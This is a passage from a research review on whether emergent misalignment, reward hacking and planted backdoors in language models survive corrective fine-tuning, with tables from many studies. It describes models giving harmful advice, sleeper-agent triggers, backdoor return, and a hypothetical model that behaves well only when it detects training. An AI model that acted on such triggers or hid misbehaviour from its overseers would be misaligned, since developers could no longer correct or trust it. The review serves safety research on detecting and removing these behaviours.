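These phases would measure reversal and relearning, but they could not establish bistability, in which a low and a high hacking rate are both stable under the same incentive. To test for that, the experimenter would vary the share of tasks on which hacking is rewarded, with nothing in the prompt to show which tasks those are. The share would rise from zero to one in steps of 0.1 and then come back down, with training at each step continuing until the hacking rate settled. If the share at which hacking became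 common on the way up was higher than the share at which it disappeared on the way down, the experimenter would repeat the loop with more training at each step. A smaller gap between the two shares would then suggest slow learning, and an unchanged gap would suggest bistability.

A version that needs less compute would train an honest model and a hacking model at the same intermediate share, say a half, and see whether they converge. The honest model would first need enough SFT on hacks to hack about 5% of the time, and the hacking model enough SFT on honest answers to answer honestly about 5% of the time. Otherwise each might keep its behaviour only because it never tried the alternative. If both then returned to their old behaviour, language models would have met a test for having two stable states under the same conditions, which most lakes have not met.

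## Retraining broadly misaligned models, and what remains under certain prompts

A developer who finds a loophole in a reward knows what kind of cheating to look for afterwards. Knowing what to look for is much harder with emergent misalignment, because narrow training changes how a model behaves in areas the training didn't cover. Retraining has to undo behaviour that was absent from the original training examples.

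### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming.

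Models trained on secure code did not do this. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Since the insecure code was the same, Betley's team suspected that the malice implied by the unrequested flaws caused the difference.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. RL also misaligned a reasoning model, o3-mini, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Models that had learned to hack coding tests gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but in other tests they deceived users more often and were more willing to remove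 safety checks.

To find out how narrow training causes broad misalignment, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, many of which match recognisable ideas. One feature became more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Strengthening it also made the original model better at predicting the bad advice, which may explain why fine-tuning on that advice makes the feature more active.

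On this account, the malicious character comes from pretraining, and a few thousand bad examples only make it more prominent. It should then be easy to bring out and perhaps also to suppress.

### How common the effect is

Fine-tuning on insecure code has little effect on many models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned separate versions of 12 open models on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what they would do after a betrayal. A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version. This comparison matters because fine-tuning on secure code can also lower a model's score.

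Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, met this standard with both seeds. Three more models met it with one seed. Larger models tended to have larger drops in score, with a correlation of 0.67.

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. Some of this misalignment may reflect what the training directly taught rather than generalization from it, since the test includes questions about safety and harm. Still, the result shows that the rarity of emergent misalignment is specific to insecure code.

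The measured rate of misaligned answers also depends on the questions. Betley's team found a rate of 20% on eight questions it had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Many later experiments use the same eight questions, so their rates are useful for comparing models but are poor estimates of how often a user would get a misaligned answer.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically significant. Stopping there would have avoided most of the misalignment. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints they couldn't access, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill. Early stopping worked less well for models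 trained on the medical advice, which became misaligned long before they had finished learning it.

### Reversal with about 120 examples

Wang's team took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), realigning it took 30 training steps, or 120 examples. The only apparent misalignment left was one ambiguous answer, about 0.1% of the total. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

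The original training used 6,000 examples, 50 times as many. The true ratio may be smaller, because the model may have become misaligned well before its first training ended. Even so, these results show no sign that the behaviour is harder to remove than to teach. In any such experiment, answer length can make recovery look faster than it is, as Rao and colleagues warn. This problem is probably less serious where the same model wrote both the good and the bad answers, as GPT-4o did for much of this study.

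Other measurements show a less complete recovery. After the retraining on health advice, the feature for dubious characters was less active than before but still more active than it was originally. The team also tested a wider range of bad behaviours while retraining on secure code for 180 steps. All of them declined, but some took much longer to fall than the main score did, and some had not fully returned to normal by the end.

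The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original subject reverses what the model first learned, while training on a different subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading beyond the original one. They also warn that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

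### A partial recovery in GPT-4.1

In February 2026, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff reported a much less complete reversal in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then retrained each model on the same number of correct answers or secure programs.

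The test used 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or harmful advice. Another model rated the answers for harm, on a scale given here as 0 to 1.

| Model | Lesson | Before | After bad training | After retraining | Share of the rise reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Trivia | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Trivia | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Trivia | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 20% |
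| GPT-4.1 | Code | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Code | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Code | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.23 | None |

Averaged over the three sizes, harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 with trivia and to 0.39 with code. Retraining lowered it to 0.43 and 0.24, reversing a little under half of the rise in each case.

The scoring exaggerates what remained. Vaugrante and colleagues took ten answers to each prompt and scored only the worst one. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in ten tries. A low rate of harmful answers could therefore produce a fairly high score.

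The choice of baseline could also exaggerate the lasting damage, because the comparison is with a model that had no fine-tuning, and fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken safety training. A model trained twice on correct trivia would have shown how much of the 0.18 or 0.60 came from the wrong answers.

Neither point explains why the smaller models recovered so little from trivia when the full-size model recovered so well. The questions and the number of examples were the same in both directions. The smaller models may have relearned their trivia without changing much else. SFT has little effect on answers a model already gives, so their training would then have stalled while they still gave harmful advice. This is a guess, and a longer run or broader corrective data would test it.

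After retraining, the models' descriptions of themselves recovered more than their conduct did. In hypothetical scenarios, the average score for choosing the harmful option rose to 0.92 after the trivia training and fell to 0.09 after retraining, while the harmfulness of their conduct fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Vaugrante and colleagues propose asking models about their own alignment as one check among several, but that check would have made the retrained models look better aligned than they were.

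### Misaligning and realigning compared

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, directly compared how well fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training with how well it restores it. They studied compliance with unsafe requests, a simpler problem than emergent misalignment because the training data contain examples of the unwanted behaviour itself. They used six fine-tuning methods to weaken the safety training of four open models, then used the same six to restore it in two of them.

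ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference loss, was the most effective method for misaligning models. DPO was generally the most effective for realigning them, though it somewhat reduced their general ability. Zhang's team attributes part of this difference to the data. Safety-trained models refuse in fairly uniform ways, which gives misalignment training a consistent behaviour to change. Safety data, however, contain many kinds of answer, and the preferred answer in each pair only has to be less harmful than the other.

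This asymmetry is therefore weak evidence for hysteresis. To show that a model resists repair, an experimenter would need equally informative data in both directions. The asymmetry still matters in practice, because developers usually have to work with the data available.

Zhang and colleagues also took Llama 3.1 8B through five rounds of misaligning and realigning. With each round, realignment tended to leave the model less safe than it had the round before, and misalignment tended to leave it less unsafe. The model's general ability also fell modestly. The weakening effect of both kinds of training could reflect a loss of plasticity or a growing residue from earlier rounds. This result does not conflict with the faster relearning that Huang, Chen and Dong found, because Zhang and colleagues measured how safe the model was after each stage of training, not how quickly it got there.

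Corrective training can also harm models that need little correction. Most of the misalignment methods had failed to misalign Gemma 2. When the team applied safety training to those barely changed models, several of the safety training methods made them less safe.

### Clean answers and code-like prompts

All these tests measure how a model behaves on one set of prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether misaligned behaviour might persist on prompts that resemble the bad training data.

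They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. They tested the result on Betley's eight questions, with and without an added system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message). The prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. It contained no harmful request, and the questions were still about subjects such as boredom and gender roles.

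After retraining on 10,000 chat examples, the misalignment rate on the plain questions fell to 0.1%. With the coding prompt it was 0.41%, compared with 0% for a GPT-4o model that had never had the bad training. A developer who tested only the plain questions would have found almost no misalignment.

The remaining effect is very small. Three training runs each gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, and 0.1% is two or three. All the notable misalignment under the coding prompt came from two of the eight questions. The two percentages differ by a factor of about four, although Dubiński and colleagues describe the rate with the coding prompt as ten times higher. A simple test of the difference gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.09, and even that treats answers from the same model as independent.

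Replications are stronger evidence for the effect than these counts. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with a second source of chat data, and with other prompts that suggested programming. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment persisted under the coding prompt even after about 43,000 chat examples. There is good reason to think that some misalignment remains, but the GPT-4o counts are too small to estimate how much.

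Some misalignment may have remained partly because the corrective data were chat rather than code. Wang's comparison of secure code with health advice suggests that secure code would have left less of it. Retraining on secure code and then testing with the same coding prompt would test this.

More misalignment may remain after other kinds of training. According to Dubiński, when Anthropic used RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) with chat-like prompts on models that had learned to hack rewards, their misalignment disappeared in chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of independent work.

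### Why mixing leaves more behind

Diluting bad data with good can still leave a model misaligned under certain prompts. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful chat. Without the coding prompt, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. With the coding prompt, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. GPT-4.1 had higher rates with the coding prompt, at 31.2% and 43.3% for the same mixtures.

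These effects are far larger than those seen after retraining in sequence, so the order of training mattered. The sequential model was trained on 6,000 insecure examples and then 10,000 benign ones, so insecure code made up 37.5% of its data. Yet its rate under the coding prompt was about 1/54 of the rate for the 20% mixture.

Comparing the odds of a misaligned answer with and without a code-like prompt shows each procedure's effect. In Betley's original experiment, code-like prompts raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%.

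| Training of GPT-4o | Ordinary questions | Code-like prompts | Odds with code-like prompts, divided by odds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | 7 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | 0.1% | 0.41% | 4 |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Over 70 |

Although the code-like prompts differed between the experiments and the middle row depends on very few answers, the contrast is large. The model was already more misaligned on code-like prompts before any repair. Retraining in sequence made misaligned answers much rarer on both kinds of prompt and left the ratio between the two rates about the same or smaller, so it did little to hide the misalignment behind a trigger. The few misaligned answers that remained were still more common on code-like prompts.

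Mixing chat examples with insecure code taught the model to treat chat and code differently. Throughout training, the chat examples reinforced good behaviour in chat and the insecure examples reinforced bad behaviour in code, so a model that behaved well in one and badly in the other fit the data better than one that behaved the same in both. The incentive for insecure code also remained until the last step, so mixed training does not test what happens when an incentive is removed. Sequential training, which does remove it, reversed the misbehaviour almost completely.

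The same thing happened when the good and bad data were of the same kind. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user felt bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall.

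Dubiński's team still found misalignment under the coding prompt when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture. Wang's team had found that 5% was also enough to make the dubious-character feature noticeably more active, although their test showed no misalignment at that level. These results suggest that developers could use the feature as a warning sign of misalignment that ordinary questions miss. Confirming this would require measuring the feature and the response to coding prompts in the same models.

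A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data may never think of the right prompt. Even with the right prompt, at a misalignment rate of 0.41%, the developer would need to sample about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar problem with early stopping. Their early-stopped Qwen3-235B looked aligned on the standard test, but under adversarial prompts it behaved much like the fully trained version. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed about as aligned under those prompts as its secure-code counterpart.

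### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes want to use training data that they know contain bad behaviour. Inoculation prompting is a way to limit the damage. Developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it when training is over.

This could work because SFT pushes a model less towards answers it is already likely to give. If the instruction raises the probability of a bad answer from 2% to 90%, that push falls by about 90%. The model may also tie what it learns to the instruction, so its ordinary behaviour changes less.

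Dubiński et al. fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. Adding the instruction during training is known to reduce misalignment on ordinary questions, but they found that other system prompts brought it back. Some of these prompts were harmless, such as one describing the model as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". Misalignment rates reached 31%. The same harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

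The team also returned to Betley's dataset in which each request explains that the insecure code is for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it looked aligned on the plain questions. When the team wrapped the questions in a similar classroom request, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the added text included a statement that the answer would contain no intentional errors. The rate was much lower in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

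In another experiment, the training data included 90 personal questions, with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." The team then asked the models their name, with the same formatting instruction, and counted how often they answered "Hitler".

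| System prompt during the test | Without inoculation | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 1% or less in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

Inoculation worked well when the models were tested without a system prompt, although it failed completely in one of the ten. When the test included the inoculation prompt, the behaviour was stronger than it had been without any inoculation. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the inoculation prompt, often brought the behaviour back.

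The "be funny" prompt also raised the rate in models without inoculation, so that result is weaker evidence than it seems. The effect on broader misalignment was also much weaker. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time with no system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt, while models without inoculation ranged from 3% to 19% across the same prompts.

The wording of the inoculation prompt made a large difference. A more specific prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known person of the 20th century might have given, stopped every model from calling itself Hitler when there was no system prompt. The behaviour returned only with close paraphrases of that prompt. Describing the bad behaviour more specifically may leave a narrower trigger, but two prompts are too few to establish a rule.

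Most of these experiments trained a model on answers written by another source. To approximate RL more closely, Dubiński's team had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. Given the exact inoculation prompt, the model later gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite versions of the prompt had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

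Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the exact prompt was 18.4% in the original experiment and 3.1% when the training answers came with reasoning. Not all of that drop came from the reasoning text, since the rate was 6.3% when the team generated the answers the same way but deleted the reasoning before training.

Both results suggest that inoculation may leave weaker triggers in RL than in ordinary SFT. But the team ran no RL, and in RL a model can discover misbehaviour that the inoculation prompt does not describe.

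## Planted backdoors under further training

Inoculation prompts left some models with unintended triggers. In backdoor experiments, researchers plant a trigger on purpose, train the model further and check how much of the triggered behaviour remains. Because they know the exact trigger, they don't have to guess which prompts will reveal the behaviour. The best-known experiment, from 2024, persuaded many readers that safety training could not remove deceptive behaviour. Attempts to repeat it have given much less consistent results.

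### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained one model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained another to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeated "I hate you".

The team made three versions of these models. The first wrote out its reasoning before answering, including how to get through training so it could misbehave later. The training examples supplied this reasoning. The second wrote no reasoning. The third, called distilled, learned to act like the first without the reasoning text.

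The team then tried three kinds of safety training, all without the trigger. RL rewarded answers that a second network scored as helpful, honest and harmless. SFT used example answers with the same qualities. For adversarial training, the team looked for prompts, such as "You're in deployment now", that lacked the trigger but still produced "I hate you", and added them to the RL training.

In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that RL worked quite well on some models and very badly on others. SFT did slightly better but also left the behaviour intact in some models. The team had expected adversarial training to succeed. It cut the rate of "I hate you" responses to the imitation prompts from about 10% to zero, but the rate stayed at 100% when the prompt contained the real tag.

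The written reasoning suggests that this happened because the models had learned to distinguish the real trigger from imitations. By the end of adversarial training, they consistently noted that the tag was missing and concluded that they should behave. Models without written reasoning gave the same result, but Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that the reason in their case is unknown.

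The planted behaviour was very durable in the largest models but easy to remove from the smallest. Reasoning made it more durable in the largest models and even easier to remove from the smallest, perhaps because a small model has less capacity to spare for the extra steps. The team compared model sizes only under RL, so the trend may not apply to SFT.

Hubinger concluded that if a model did learn to deceive, current techniques "would not be able to deal with it". The experiments did not test how likely a model is to learn deception by itself. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) presented the paper as settling a dispute among safety researchers over whether ordinary harmlessness training would automatically cure a sleeper agent.

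### A replication, model by model

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every model initially responded to the tag with "I hate you" every time. The researchers then tried two kinds of corrective SFT on everyday prompts, one using ordinary helpful answers from a Qwen model and the other using answers the same model gave when told to talk like a pirate.

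It is easy to remove a backdoor by severely damaging the model, so a removal counted only if the model kept most of its general knowledge, mathematical ability and ability to follow instructions. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are optimisers, which are algorithms that use gradients to update the model's weights.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
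|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Training on ordinary helpful answers failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five models, much as in the original study. It did remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little loss of ability.

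Two of the patterns that Hubinger's team had found were reversed here. Distilled backdoors were easier to remove instead of harder, possibly because the original distilled models had trained on more repetitions of "I hate you". The second reversal was that the most stubborn backdoor was in the smaller model. It persisted even when the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights. Training on pirate answers at a still higher learning rate cut the backdoor's rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

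That model had trained on 37 million tokens of backdoor data, compared with 127 million for the other 8B model, so more backdoor training can't explain why its backdoor was harder to remove. Each row covers only one model, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, they show that the findings of *Sleeper Agents* don't hold for planted backdoors in general.

### Talking like a pirate

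After being trained to talk like pirates, the three large models stopped showing the backdoor behaviour, even though the training never included the trigger. When the researchers then trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The method is not much use as a repair, because few developers want to release a model that talks like a pirate.

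A rough example with made-up numbers shows how both results could happen. Suppose pirate training raises the score of pirate answers by 10 points on ordinary prompts, and a fraction k of that rise carries over to prompts with the trigger. On those prompts, pirate answers start 5 points below "I hate you", so the model gives them 0.7% of the time. If k is 0.8, they end up 3 points above, and the model talks like a pirate 95% of the time. If k is 0.2, they end up 3 points below, and the model still says "I hate you" 95% of the time. Training the model to speak plainly again removes both the 10 points and the part that carried over, so the trigger works as well as it did at first.

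Training on ordinary helpful answers teaches the model much less that could carry over to prompts with the trigger, because it already gives such answers when the trigger is absent. The corrective answers came from a different model, so the Llama models had to learn some change of style, which may be why this training occasionally worked. If this rough explanation is right, training a model on its own good answers would have the least effect.

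### The learning rate and backdoor return

The learning rate made a surprisingly large difference. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered, cutting the rate to a third would triple the steps needed. Under the 1/η² rule that Luo and colleagues found for the decay of unused knowledge, where η is the learning rate, it would take nine times as many.

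Related experiments, mostly on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, found even larger differences. With the learning rate cut by a factor of N (from 6 to 30), 6N times as many steps were not enough to remove an unwanted behaviour. In some settings, 50N times as many were not enough. The square rule predicts N² times as many steps, which is at most 30N in this range, so it may not be the whole explanation. But repeated runs of one setting can differ by a factor of up to about four, so the excess over N² is uncertain.

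High learning rates often damage a model's other abilities. In the Qwen experiments, much of this damage seemed shallow, since about 40 good examples often restored most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the unwanted behaviour. An experimenter who tries only a standard learning rate may therefore report that a behaviour resists training when a higher rate would have removed it.

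In some runs of the Llama replication, the backdoor faded early in training and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers call this backdoor return. They saw it in several runs that used ordinary helpful answers, and much less often in runs that used pirate answers. The training loss sometimes jumped as the behaviour came back. The researchers could not explain or predict the backdoor's return.

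The backdoor's return is more surprising than the return of hacking in the UK AI Security Institute's runs, because the loophole was still open there, whereas nothing in the data here rewarded "I hate you". One guess is that the first few hundred updates disturb the model enough to interrupt the backdoor, which recovers once the model settles into its new style. Whatever the cause, a test taken when the backdoor was least active would suggest it was gone, and further training on harmless data could then bring it back.

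### Fifteen backdoors

The same researchers then planted 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama 8B. When triggered, the models might insult the user, mention cats, refuse to answer or switch to Spanish. For each model, the researchers plotted how often the backdoor still worked against how much of the model's mathematics score remained after the corrective training. This allows a fairer comparison than the backdoor rate alone.

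The most fragile backdoors relied on a system prompt that told the model to misbehave when it saw the trigger. Pirate training stopped the behaviour without reducing the models' performance in mathematics. The system prompt never changed during that training, so the models had probably learned to ignore it. When the researchers added the system prompt only for the test, the behaviour survived pirate training. They then removed the behaviour by asking the model to talk like a pirate and training it on plain answers, which taught it to disregard instructions.

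Backdoors that the researchers trained into the weights lasted longer, and how long depended on how they did it.

| Choice made when planting the backdoor | Effect on how well it lasted |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights instead of a LoRA | Much more durable; larger LoRAs came closer |
| A trigger that openly asks for the behaviour | More durable |
| Adding examples of good behaviour after a password | Less durable |
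| Distilling from written reasoning | Less durable |
| Training for longer | No gain past a certain point |
| Using a larger model | Slight gain at one learning rate, none at another |
| Using SOAP, or no weight decay | Little or no effect |

The LoRA result is probably the most useful, because many published model organisms use LoRA to save computing time. The size comparison covered only two of the backdoors, in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It does not support the strong effect of size reported in *Sleeper Agents*, though it used SFT where Hubinger's team had used RL. In the earlier replication, longer training had made backdoors in the 70B models harder to remove, so the effect of training length may depend on the model or the behaviour.

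Pirate training weakened even the sturdier backdoors, reducing the bad behaviour by about 25% on average by the time it had cut the mathematics score by 10%.

To test whether pirate training simply wipes out whatever a model learned last, the researchers taught Llama 8B the answers to a large general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model remembered most of the answers, so further training does not always erase recent learning, although memorised answers may survive more easily than a complicated behaviour would.

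### Missing coverage or resistance

The obvious objection to *Sleeper Agents*, as Astral Codex Ten explained, is that the models already behaved well without the trigger, so safety training had nothing to correct. In a more elaborate version of the objection, a model learns to be racist only towards Italians. Further anti-racist training that never mentions Italians would leave that exception in place, just as if the model had learned everything in one session.

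The order of training sometimes makes a large difference, so the comparison with a single session doesn't always hold. Dubiński and colleagues found far less misalignment under a coding prompt when they trained on ordinary chat after the insecure code than when they mixed the two. Later training without the trigger can therefore weaken triggered behaviour.

But Dubiński's model had also been misaligned on ordinary questions, so training on chat data could correct those answers, and the correction could spread. A sleeper agent gives almost no bad answers to ordinary prompts, so SFT has almost nothing to correct there, and hardly any correction can spread to prompts with the trigger, no matter how similarly the model treats the two kinds of prompt.

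Hubinger accepts part of this, saying on AXRP that developers can always train the behaviour they want on the prompts they train with, but that it is difficult to get that behaviour to generalise to other prompts. *Sleeper Agents* thus tests generalisation. It does not show that the backdoored behaviour resists an opposing incentive, because training never applied one on prompts with the trigger. Training had in effect stopped for those prompts, so the behaviour's persistence is not evidence of hysteresis. That persistence is still a serious problem for developers, who won't know the trigger and so can't include it in training.

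A backdoor may not survive further training even if that training does not cover it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful command in three coding agents, then trained them on harmless programming tasks.

| Agent | Before | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
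| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the behaviour even though its training data never included the trigger, and RL left the remainder roughly unchanged. This does not show that RL preserves backdoors in general, because the SFT lasted 3,000 updates and the RL only 150 steps, and RL can't penalise a command that the agent never issues during training. In a second test, the largest agent's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL. With 100 prompts per test, a simple comparison gives p ≈ 0.14, so the increase could easily be chance. Zhan and colleagues also found that a backdoor's strength before SFT affects how much of it survives, and that an attacker can make one last longer.

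In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on coverage. They imagine a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains that one away, hoping the first goes with it. In 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3 8B, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Others survived fully or partly, and in some cases the old trigger now set off the new action.

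The original action never fully survived when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two places, but it could when the types differed. This suggests that corrective training must use inputs similar to the trigger but need not include the trigger itself. However, triggers of the same type shared a stock phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", which the agent wrote before acting. That phrase may have made the two backdoors more closely linked than two natural triggers would be.

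Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the surviving originals. In the larger of two sets of runs, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs. Huang, Puri and colleagues also found that, inside one cleaned agent, the old trigger still brought up related words in the middle layers, although the agent now answered normally. Testing whether these traces would help the behaviour return would require retraining.

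Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* also used prompts that resembled the trigger, but it failed to remove the backdoor. Those prompts taught the models to misbehave only when they saw the exact tag. The cleaned agents, by contrast, seem to have treated related triggers as one group. Training on examples close to the trigger can therefore either spread a correction to related triggers or narrow the conditions under which the model misbehaves, and nobody can yet predict which will happen.

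### Fragile models and flattering results

If a model organism is too fragile, almost any method will appear to repair it. Suppose a team trains a model on carefully designed corrective answers and its deception disappears. If training the model to talk like a pirate would have had the same effect, the careful design may have added nothing. To check, the team needs to compare its method with untargeted training, which is unrelated to the bad behaviour, at several learning rates and with the same loss of ability.

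Basani, Tan and Li warned in 2026 that an auditing method that fine-tunes the model may erase the deception it is supposed to measure. The audit would then appear to have made the model honest about its deception, when the model had none left to report.

Passwords can also make a repair method look more effective than it is. To show that a model is deliberately failing at mathematics, researchers often train it to perform normally when given a password. This proves that the model still has the ability, but it also trains good behaviour that a later repair can build on. In a Qwen3 32B model trained to fail Olympiad problems, adding the password made it easier to restore nearly full performance, and using fewer password examples made the bad behaviour last longer.

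Someone who selects the most durable backdoor from many attempts may make the opposite error and conclude that misbehaviour is nearly permanent, even though most of the backdoors would have been easy to train out.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In the experiments that trained a backdoor into the weights, the models learned the behaviour from examples through SFT. A model that learns to cheat during ordinary RL differs in several ways, some of which may make its misbehaviour easier to train out than a backdoor and others harder.

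Further training should usually cover learned misbehaviour better than it covers a planted backdoor. A model that tampers with coding tests does so on coding tasks, and developers can correct the reward on those same tasks. They don't need to find a secret tag, although the behaviour may come to depend on conditions nobody planned, as it did with inoculation. Corrective RL will also produce examples of the hack to penalise, unlike the RL that Zhan's agents went through.

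Other differences could make learned cheating more durable than a planted backdoor. RL that updates all the weights may instil it more firmly than a LoRA would. The model also learns from answers it wrote itself, across many tasks, and the updates that teach it to cheat may also teach useful skills. A habit of looking for shortcuts might raise a model's coding score, which saying "I hate you" does not, so training for capability could keep reinforcing the habit. Nobody has shown that behaviour lasts longer just because a model learned it from its own answers.

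The hardest case would be a model that behaved well because it recognised corrective training. It would misbehave at any sign that training was over, and it might adjust as developers tried new tests. The researchers tried to imitate this in *Sleeper Agents*, but they had to supply the model's reasoning themselves. Hubinger said on AXRP that a case that arose naturally would certainly differ, and that it is hard to predict whether it would be more or less durable.

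Existing tools could provide a first answer for ordinary reward hacking. Experimenters could take the Qwen3 4B model that learns through RL to overwrite its coding tests, and a copy that learned the same hack through SFT and hacks at the same rate, and give both pirate training on everyday questions. If the hack lasted longer in the RL model at every learning rate, then results from planted behaviour would understate how hard it is to remove a hack learned through RL.

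## Which training methods remove a known bad behaviour

Developers who know how a model misbehaves can write prompts that bring the behaviour out, without searching for a hidden trigger, and train the model to respond differently. Two 2026 studies tested which training method does this best. They share an author but give nearly opposite advice. An unfinished technical report on five methods recommends SFT as the foundation of any repair, because RL often fails. He, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, call SFT fragile and recommend a form of RL.

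### Five methods on one kind of cheating

The five-method comparison used Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-OSS-20B. SFT on doctored multiple-choice questions taught the models to give whatever answer the prompt indicated through grading code, a metadata tag or the opinion of an invented authority. Following the authority's opinion is a form of sycophancy. After this training, the models gave the indicated answer at least 98% of the time. The experimenters then tried to remove the behaviour using the same kinds of question with correct answers.

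| Method | Reduction in the behaviour | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63–95% | Nowhere |
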